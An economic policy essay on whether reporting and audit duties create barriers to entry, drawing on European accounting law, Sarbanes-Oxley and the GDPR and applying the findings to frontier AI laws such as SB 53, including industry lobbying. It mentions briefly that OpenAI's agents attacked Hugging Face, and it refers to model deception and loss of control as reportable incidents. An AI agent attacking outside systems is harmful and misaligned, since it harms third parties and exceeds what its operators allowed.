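Most companies never need a licence like a bank's or a drug maker's, but nearly all have to report something. European companies publish accounts, for example, and companies must tell the authorities if thieves steal Europeans' personal data from them. Neither duty requires an official's consent. If such duties don't affect competition, as defenders of reporting suggest, industries that have them should have about as many competitors as they would without them.

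### How disclosure can help a newcomer or keep it out

Besides adding a fixed cost, a reporting duty may reveal a company's secrets. That hurts the company but can help others, including a newcomer deciding whether to enter its market.

Suppose it would cost a newcomer $10 million to enter a market that one company already supplies. The newcomer thinks it has a 40% chance of taking in $20 million and a 60% chance of taking in nothing. Its expected revenue is $8 million, so it stays out. If the law makes the established company publish its accounts, the newcomer can see which outcome to expect. It then enters only if it would take in $20 million, and makes a profit of $10 million. If it also had to spend $1 million filing its own reports, it would still make $9 million.

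But those reports might also show the established company which of the newcomer's products was worth copying. If copying halved the newcomer's revenue to $10 million, the newcomer would lose $1 million and should stay out after all. Exempting small companies avoids this problem, because the newcomer can then read its rival's accounts without publishing its own.

Investors and customers can use the information too. A bank may lend to a company whose owners it has never met, and a customer can check whether a cheap supplier is about to go bankrupt. Companies tend to oppose disclosure, saying it reveals secrets, but VoxEU notes that they may be using this complaint to hide other reasons for avoiding scrutiny.

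### Accounts and audits in Europe

European law requires companies with limited liability to publish audited accounts, even if they don't sell shares to the public. Small companies can usually publish a much shorter version and skip the audit. A company typically counts as small unless it exceeds two of three limits: about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees. Around 90% of companies qualify.

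Breuer (2021), in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?*, used these limits and about 115 million yearly company records to study competition in 26 countries. Some countries, such as Denmark and Sweden, set different limits for accounts than for audits, so Breuer could estimate the effect of each duty separately.

Breuer compared industries within the same country and year rather than comparing countries directly, because a country with strict rules may differ from its neighbours in many other ways. A reporting threshold of 50 employees covers more companies in an industry that needs many workers than in one that relies on machines. If the duty affects competition, competition should differ between those industries.

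Another problem was that a growing industry has more companies above the limits, regardless of the law. Breuer therefore estimated the usual range of company sizes in each industry across Europe and calculated how many companies of those sizes each country's limits would cover. This method could still give wrong results if a country had another policy that affected the same industries in the same way.

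The original results supported the case for reporting. When the law required another 10% of an industry's companies to publish full accounts, the entry rate, measured as the share of companies no more than two years old, rose by 6% of its average. In an average industry, that implies a rise from 18.3% to about 19.4%. The largest companies' share of the market fell, and profit margins became more alike. When the law required another 10% of companies to have an audit, the entry rate fell by 11% of its average, which implies a fall from 18.3% to about 16.3%.

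However, Breuer (2025) published a correction to the paper because of errors in the computer code that calculated how many companies each duty covered. The revised results give weaker evidence that publishing accounts increases competition, and mixed evidence on whether it encourages entry, so the 6% figure is no longer a good reason to think that disclosure attracts newcomers. The revised results still show that compulsory audits are a barrier to entry.

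Requiring audits may harm entry more than requiring published accounts because audits bring less benefit. Published accounts give outsiders new information, while an audit mainly makes existing information more reliable. Companies that need an audit to persuade a bank will often pay for one voluntarily, so the law adds costs mostly for companies that had decided an audit wasn't worth the money. In the original results, mandatory audits discouraged smaller entrants the most.

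Good accounts may also help the company that keeps them. NBER's *Financial Reporting Practices and Firm Productivity* describes research on private American companies, which the law does not require to have audits. Differences in the quality of their financial reporting can explain more than 10% of the differences in their productivity. But well-run companies may also keep better accounts, so requiring better accounts might not make companies more productive.

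### Disclosure and innovation

The fear about secrets seems justified for some companies. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) used the same kind of European size limits to study the effects of making companies publish their accounts. Fewer companies innovated, but the industry's total spending on innovation did not fall.

The two results are consistent if larger companies took over research that smaller ones gave up. Suppose five small companies each stop spending €1 million a year on research, while a large competitor spends €5 million a year more. The total is the same, but customers now depend on one company for new products instead of several. Breuer and colleagues found that the published information helped other companies, especially larger ones, and that innovation became concentrated among fewer, mostly larger companies. They found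 similar effects when Germany began to enforce its reporting rules more strictly.

According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, disclosure discouraged innovation most among smaller companies in niche markets with few competitors. A likely reason is that a one-product company's accounts show how profitable that product is, while a large company's accounts combine many products and reveal less about each one. Breuer and colleagues caution that the shift towards larger companies could reflect features of the European setting.

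This is the best evidence that a pure reporting duty can favour large companies. It also shows that the filing cost may not be the main problem. An accountant might prepare a niche company's accounts for a few thousand euros, but the company could lose far more if a rival used them to find its most profitable product.

### The American rule on internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 makes managers report on their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. It also makes larger companies hire an outside auditor to check those controls. An AI law would have a similar structure if it required a developer to publish a safety framework and pay someone to check that the developer followed it.

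American companies could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) if their public float, the value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this limit to separate the rule's effects from everything else happening to companies at the time. A company with a public float of $74 million is much like one with a float of $76 million, except that only the second had to comply immediately.

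Companies that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but an early version of the study, as summarised by Sequence Inc., found that the rule also effectively doubled audit fees. Iliev concluded that compliance, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Investors stood to gain from more reliable accounts, so the fall in value suggests they thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

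A lower market value makes it harder for a company to raise money, but it reduces competition only if some companies close, shrink or never start. The long-term effect could also be different. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) points to studies suggesting that better disclosure could have encouraged investment by making it cheaper for companies to raise money.

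The evidence is clearer that some companies stayed small to avoid the rule. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007) found that companies below the $75 million limit kept their exemption by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of 1,095 small public companies that compared those just below the limit with those just above it. Before the Act, both groups were about equally likely to issue common stock. Afterwards they diverged, and some companies below the limit seem to have borrowed instead of selling shares, because selling shares would have increased their float.

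The exemption therefore protected small companies but discouraged some of them from growing into stronger competitors. SB 53 creates a similar incentive at $500 million in revenue. It is probably weaker, because a company has to turn business away to hold down its revenue, whereas it can hold down its public float by borrowing or paying out cash.

### What the EU's privacy law requires

Critics of AI regulation often mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It has some reporting duties, but it also restricts what companies may do with personal data, as the table shows.

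| GDPR duty | Kind of duty | Closest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the regulator and the people affected about a data breach | Reporting | Incident report |
| Tell users why a company wants their data and who will receive it | Reporting | Transparency report |
| Get consent, or have another legal basis, before using personal data | Restriction on conduct | None |
| Use as little personal data as possible | Restriction on conduct | None |
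| Correct or erase a person's data on request | Restriction on conduct | None |

The restrictions can cost a company much more than the reports. A free app that shows personalised advertisements can describe its use of data in an afternoon, but it may lose much of its income if users refuse consent. The fines are also much larger. They can reach 4% of worldwide revenue, or $2 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

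### Google, Facebook and smaller technology vendors

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts these vendors, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018 from what appeared to be a French computer and recorded each site's vendors before and after the GDPR took effect.

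One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using about 15% fewer technology vendors. They mainly dropped smaller ones. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 100 for a market with a hundred equal companies. If every vendor had lost the same proportion of its customers, the index would not have changed. It rose by 17%, from 146 to 171.

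Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Among the other vendors, the index fell by 6%. When websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market became more concentrated. Even sites that the law did not cover, because their audiences were outside the EU, reduced their connections to vendors.

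A website's owner has good reasons to prefer a large, well-known vendor under such a law. The owner can be liable if a vendor misuses visitors' data, and a large vendor may seem more likely to comply. A large vendor may also offer a better service, so an owner who has to drop a vendor will probably drop the smaller one. Neither reason depends on the vendor's own compliance costs, so a small vendor could complete its paperwork cheaply and still lose customers worried about their own legal risk.

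The effect had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, when vendor use and concentration were both close to their earlier levels. Advertising was an exception, with vendor use still 6% lower and concentration 6% higher. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have come to fear enforcement less. But the industry had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the sudden change in May than for the rest of the year. They also did not observe prices, so they can't say whether the surviving vendors charged more.

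Large companies in other industries may have benefited too. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) studied lenders and payment networks in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. Those with more of their business exposed to the GDPR had larger increases in revenue and operating income after its introduction. The study included only very large companies, so it can't show whether they gained at the expense of smaller rivals.

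### Did a third of apps disappear because of the GDPR?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) makes the most dramatic claim about the GDPR, that it drove out about a third of the apps available in Google's app store. The study covered 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. The rate of new app releases fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. The paper estimates that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32%, not counting any gain in privacy.

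They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. Both compliance work and lost income seem to have mattered, since 85% complained of administrative burdens and 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the estimate of departures is probably too high. In December 2017, Google announced that it would start removing outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps then disappeared on a single day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which already removed outdated apps regularly, had no similar drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Google store's revenue, so a European law is unlikely to have eliminated a third of the world's apps.

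The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as large in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up could not have affected. But the fall began before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers saw the law coming, although the app market may also have been slowing down already. There was no good way to check, because the law applied to any app with European users, wherever it came from.

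The survey is probably the most reliable evidence that the GDPR deterred some newcomers, even though it covers only developers in one country who were still in business. It doesn't measure how much of the effect came from reporting. A developer who withdrew an app might have done so to avoid the paperwork, the limits on advertising, or the risk of a fine.

### Why medium-sized companies can bear the heaviest burden

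Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the smallest companies do not always spend the largest share of their money on compliance, as they would if only fixed costs mattered. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each was related to regulation, and combined the ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On their most conservative measure, the average company spent 1.34% of its wage bill on complying with regulations.

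The share of wages spent on compliance was highest for companies with about 500 employees. It was 47% higher than for the smallest companies and 18% higher than for the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1% of their wages on compliance, medium-sized ones would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The largest companies therefore have an advantage over medium-sized ones, but not over the smallest.

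Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions that small companies lose as they grow, and the fall to economies of scale, since a large company can hire specialists to handle compliance for the whole business. They found no evidence that differences in how strictly agencies enforced the rules contributed. An AI law that exempted small developers would produce a similar pattern. According to Fortune (2024), such exemptions make it easier to start a small company but create "a big hill to climb" for one that wants to expand.

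These figures combine many kinds of rules, though not tax rules, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of reporting. They also cover only existing companies, so they leave out founders who gave up after reading the rules. Trebbi and colleagues did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning how to comply. The burden could therefore be heavier for newcomers than for small companies that are already running.

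### What carries over to frontier AI

A company's accounts show where its profits are, which can attract a new competitor or help an established one copy a product. An AI developer's safety framework shows how it tests for dangerous abilities and protects its model weights. A newcomer could use the framework to save money on its own compliance, but would learn little about whether entering the market would be profitable. Safety reports should therefore do less than financial disclosure to attract new competitors, which is the main benefit for competition, and less to help established firms copy products, which is the main danger.

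Reports from AI developers would still give competitors some useful information. If a leading developer reported that its new model could find software flaws all earlier models had missed, competitors would learn that this was possible and might change their research plans. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which protects a small laboratory with one valuable method much better than European accounting law protects a niche company with one profitable product.

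SB 53's revenue threshold works like the exemption in the earlier example, because a new laboratory can read its rivals' frameworks before it has to publish its own. A law that applied the full duties to every developer above a compute threshold would take away that advantage.

Compulsory audits seem to deter newcomers in Europe, but the companies involved are much smaller than frontier developers. A company at SB 53's $500 million threshold has more than 50 times the revenue of one with €8 million in sales. A $900,000 audit would take the same share of the larger company's revenue as a €14,400 audit would of the smaller one's. The European evidence would be more relevant to a law that required audits of AI start-ups with little revenue.

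SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so a hospital that uses an AI model doesn't risk a fine under the law if the developer files a bad report. If a later law made hospitals and banks responsible for their AI suppliers' safety practices, they might drop less familiar suppliers, as websites did with their vendors in 2018. A small developer could then lose customers even if it were exempt from every reporting duty.

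The small number of frontier developers also makes any effect hard to detect. Suppose a rule reduces entry by 11%, as Breuer originally estimated for audits. An industry that would normally gain 100 new companies a year would gain 89, and economists could find the difference in the data. If a new frontier developer normally appeared once every two years, the same rule would keep out about one company every 18 years. Economists could not reliably measure that effect, even if the missing company would have brought prices down.

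## Who shapes the rules and whether reporting leads to licensing

How legislators wrote these laws is easier to check than how the laws affect new companies. If the critics are right, the legislative record should show established companies shaping the rules to disadvantage their competitors, and cheap reporting duties turning into expensive licensing requirements.

### A test for capture

A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is good. To show the kind of capture they describe, critics need evidence that the company changed the rule and that the change burdened its competitors more than itself.

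Suppose a bill would cost frontier developers $4 million a year each but exempt those with less than $500 million in revenue. If the market leader persuades legislators to halve the cost, it has influenced the law, but the smallest covered company saves the largest share of its revenue. If the leader instead persuades them to drop the exemption, its own cost doesn't change, while a small challenger's rises from nothing to $4 million. Only dropping the exemption would meet the test.

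Many scholars define capture more broadly. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues define it as any outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By that definition, a company that gets a useful audit requirement dropped has captured the law, even if its smaller rivals also benefit.

### What experts expected in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before any American state had a frontier AI law. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, but to nobody working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Interviewees most often mentioned influence through agenda-setting (in 15 interviews), followed by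 direct advocacy (13).

Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said that developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Another, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

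In an explanation closer to the critics' argument, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. A reporting duty could easily work this way without the leading company corrupting anyone or even asking for a change to the bill.

Smaller companies lobby as well. Two interviewees mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Investors have also used their money to oppose regulation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology, and one interviewee said many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose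 AI.

### Who supported and opposed SB 53

Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, as KQED reported in September 2025. The company preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but argued that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on rules (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's letter to legislators fits the staffer's explanation. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without such a law competition might push developers to disclose less. But it also praised the exemptions for smaller companies. It endorsed the bill three days after the last major amendments, and the public file doesn't show that it had asked for any change that hurt a competitor.

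In OpenAI's letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to let the federal government test its models, so the proposal would have saved it work. A large competitor that had done neither would have had to sign one of the two or follow the state's rules in full. The proposal would not have hurt start-ups, because the letter also asked California to exempt smaller developers.

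Trade groups made the request that comes closest to meeting the test. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, reproduces their joint letter. They objected that the bill focused on large developers even though a small company could also build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their largest members would have had to comply anyway, so extending the full duties to small developers would have burdened only those members' smaller rivals.

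This isn't conclusive. The California Report had made the same point about small companies, and the groups quoted it. They may also have hoped that a wider bill would draw more opposition and fail. Their other requests would have helped companies of every size. For example, they wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine and an end to the duty to justify redactions. In any case, the legislature kept the revenue threshold.

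### Whom the amendments helped

SB 53 was much lighter than SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what the bill's sponsors left out, including annual audits, duties before training, and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Critics had called the shutdown requirement a barrier to open-source development, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Dropping that requirement therefore helped open-weight developers, many of which compete with the market leaders.

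The change in penalties from SB 1047 to SB 53 helped the largest developers most. SB 1047 limited the penalty for a first violation to 10% of training cost, while SB 53 sets a flat limit of $1 million. That lowers the maximum by 90% for a $100 million training run and by 99% for a $1 billion run, although a company that obeys the law gains nothing from the reduction.

Legislators continued to change SB 53 in the summer of 2025. In July, according to an earlier analysis by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered any developer above 10^26 FLOP. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. It also added annual audits, but delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditing firms would exist. By September the legislature had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine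 from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, these and other amendments responded to opponents' concerns.

| Change to SB 53, July to September 2025 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| No audits | Saves every large developer money, and the smallest of them the largest share of revenue |
| Revenue threshold raised from $100 million to $500 million | Helps only companies between the two figures |
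| Maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million | Helps any large developer that breaks the law, especially a smaller one |
| Assessments of risk from internal use kept confidential | Helps companies with powerful unreleased models |
| Basic duties for developers below the revenue threshold | Adds a small cost for newcomers |
| No power for the attorney general to redefine who is covered | Could hurt newcomers later |

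The three best-known changes, listed at the top of the table, all fail the test. If an audit costs $900,000, removing it saves 0.9% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. The higher revenue threshold doesn't help OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but it exempts a challenger with $300 million in revenue from writing a framework.

The other three changes are less favourable to newcomers. The July bill would have required large developers to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and newcomers could have learned from them. Under the final law, large developers send the state a confidential summary instead. A developer with $50 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP would have had no duties under the committee's July amendments, but it has the basic duties under the final law. These cost about $39,500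 a year, on the earlier estimate.

The loss of the attorney general's power could matter more in the long run. The July version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer every year, but only to keep it aimed at well-resourced companies at the frontier. Adding smaller companies would have required a new law. The attorney general could have raised the threshold as computing got cheaper, but now only the legislature can. There is no sign that a leading developer asked for this change so that the law would cover its future rivals. Opponents may simply not have trusted an official with the power to change which companies the law covers.

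Most of the pressure from industry thus weakened SB 53 or exempted smaller companies from it. That is still capture on the broader definition if the stronger version would have been better for the public. The changes to the definition of a critical safety incident suggest it might have been. The July version included theft of a model's weights even if nobody was injured, loss of control even if it only damaged property, and deception by a model without proof of increased catastrophic risk. Under that wording, California would have had a stronger case for requiring a report on the Hugging Face attack.

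### New York, Illinois and OpenAI's change of position

New York narrowed its law in much the same way. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act originally required developers to use outside evaluators, but that requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final limits. Illinois, by contrast, kept its audit requirement.

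OpenAI, by contrast, has moved toward supporting stricter rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company fought SB 1047, did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, and then backed the stricter laws in New York and Illinois. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and strengthen security throughout development.

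This request could meet the test. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has already paid for them, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs, while a competitor might have to start from nothing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, as warning that the cost would fall on "smaller upstarts" and could protect OpenAI from competition. Kimura's company might well gain from a monitoring requirement, which makes his warning more credible. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

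Whether the duty would entrench incumbents depends largely on which companies would have to comply. If it applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, OpenAI's main competitors could afford it. If it applied to every developer above 10^26 FLOP, a new laboratory with no revenue would have to monitor its first large training run. Because the safeguards use computing power, monitoring should cost more for larger runs, which would make the duty less regressive than one that consisted only of paperwork.

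The clearest case of a company shaping a rule is the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026. Its low compute threshold would cover developers that the state laws do not, but the financial test in Anthropic's framework would exempt most newcomers. Congress had not passed it, or any other frontier AI bill, by early December. So far, critics can point to requests that might have burdened smaller rivals, but not to a law that gave a leading developer what it wanted and harmed those rivals.

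### The lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down

Leading developers could also restrict competition by agreement, without help from the state. On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

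The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements like these.

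The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives liked the same idea. The case was still at an early stage in October, and no court had yet certified a class, a step that would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

Even if the plaintiffs win, the case will have little bearing on regulation. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for new rules or an antitrust exemption. American law has long treated lobbying differently from private agreements. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid railways to campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers. A joint campaign for a licence that kept out start-ups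 would probably be legal too, even if it were harmful.

The case does suggest why companies that agree to slow down might want a law as well. If the leaders are six months ahead and pause for six months while the companies behind them keep working, their lead disappears. A law that slowed the other companies too would prevent this. The leaders therefore have a motive to seek rules for the whole industry, but they would also have reason to seek them if they sincerely thought that racing ahead was dangerous.

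The companies would not easily get such rules. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption. President Trump rejected their calls for regulation and asked why they would want rules that could bankrupt them.

### Whether reporting is a first step towards licensing

A critic could accept that today's reporting laws are cheap and still oppose them because they might make a licence more likely. Suppose reporting costs a developer $450,300 a year, the high estimate for the Commerce Department's rule, and a licence would cost it $25 million a year, the capital cost of a three-month wait for a $1 billion model. A reporting law that raised the chance of a licence by two percentage points would add $500,000 to the developer's expected yearly costs, more than the reports themselves. A reporting law that lowered the chance by two points would reduce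 those expected costs by $500,000, which would more than cover the reports.

Reporting duties could make licensing more likely. Once a legislature has defined frontier developers and told an office to receive their reports, the legislature can add an approval step with a short amendment. Congress did something similar with chemicals in 2016, although that change came 40 years after the original law. Audits could also make licensing more likely, because they create firms that know how to judge a developer's safety measures and would profit from more of that work.

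Several events of 2026 fit this pattern. Illinois passed a law requiring audits. Reuters reported that six leading companies agreed, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California's advisers recommended independent testing throughout training and release. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before release.

The timing doesn't suggest that reporting laws caused the push for approval. California considered the much stricter SB 1047 before it had a reporting law, and the federal government had no reporting law for frontier developers when it began to consider reviewing models before release. CSIS attributes that federal change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. After Mythos's restricted release in April 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett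 said officials were studying a process to ensure that future models were "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Compliance with the order that followed in June was voluntary, however.

The Hugging Face attack also led to calls for stricter rules, though it produced no incident report under SB 53. Frightening new abilities and accidents seem to have strengthened the case for licensing more than reporting laws have. States without reporting laws would probably face the same pressure after a serious accident, with less information to guide their response.

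The bills that became law were also weakened along the way. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. None of the newer state bills it examined revived the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. One legislature removed the audits from its own bill, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to move steadily towards licensing.

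Good reports could even show that a licence is unnecessary. If they showed that developers found and fixed dangerous abilities before release, supporters of licensing would have to explain what an official's approval could add. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports by January 1, 2027, so legislators will soon have some evidence to examine.

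A few years without a reported incident would be only weak evidence that the risk is low, though. A simple statistical rule is that after n trials without an incident, we can be about 95% confident that the chance of one is below 3/n per trial. If developers release 20 frontier models a year for three years and report no incidents, that is 60 trials, and the chance of an incident could still be as high as 5% per release. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 releases without an incident, or 15 years at the same rate. The rule also assumes that companies report every incident and that older models are a good guide to newer, more powerful ones.

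The definition of an incident could also affect whether reporting leads to licensing. Under SB 53, the state's summary could show no critical incidents for a year that included the Hugging Face attack. Legislators might then conclude that a licence was unnecessary, when their definition was just too narrow to count the attack. A wider definition would make a record of no incidents more convincing.

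### How several cheap laws add up

Reporting could also become expensive without ever turning into licensing, if many governments each required slightly different reports. The earlier estimate assumed that a developer's first set of filings costs $450,300 and that adapting them for another jurisdiction takes 30% as long. For n jurisdictions, the yearly cost is

$450,300 × (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1))

| Jurisdictions | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
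|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450,300 | 0.09% |
| 3 | $720,480 | 0.14% |
| 10 | $1.7 million | 0.33% |
| 50 | $7.1 million | 1.4% |

Nearly all of this is a fixed cost. A company with $50 billion in revenue could file in all 50 states for 0.01% of that.

The laws differ in small ways. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while CSIS notes that the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The EU also requires developers to keep documents for ten years, while most other frameworks with such a requirement set it at about five years after a model's life ends. A developer can handle some of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, for example by reporting every incident within two days. That saves legal work, but the strictest government then effectively sets the rule for the others.

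Companies sometimes exaggerate the problem of differing state laws. OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier developers, and by mid-2026 only California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier safety laws of this kind. On these assumptions, complying with three laws costs about $270,000 a year more than complying with one.

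Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for more uniform rules. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* explains that OpenAI now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis for a national standard. These requests don't prove good intentions, since uniform rules would save large companies money too, but a market leader that wanted to use compliance costs against smaller rivals should prefer a patchwork of different rules.

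States could achieve much of the saving without waiting for Congress. If each state accepted reports written for another, and adapting them took 5% rather than 30% of the time needed to write the first set, filing in all 50 states would cost about $1.6 million a year instead of $7.1 million.
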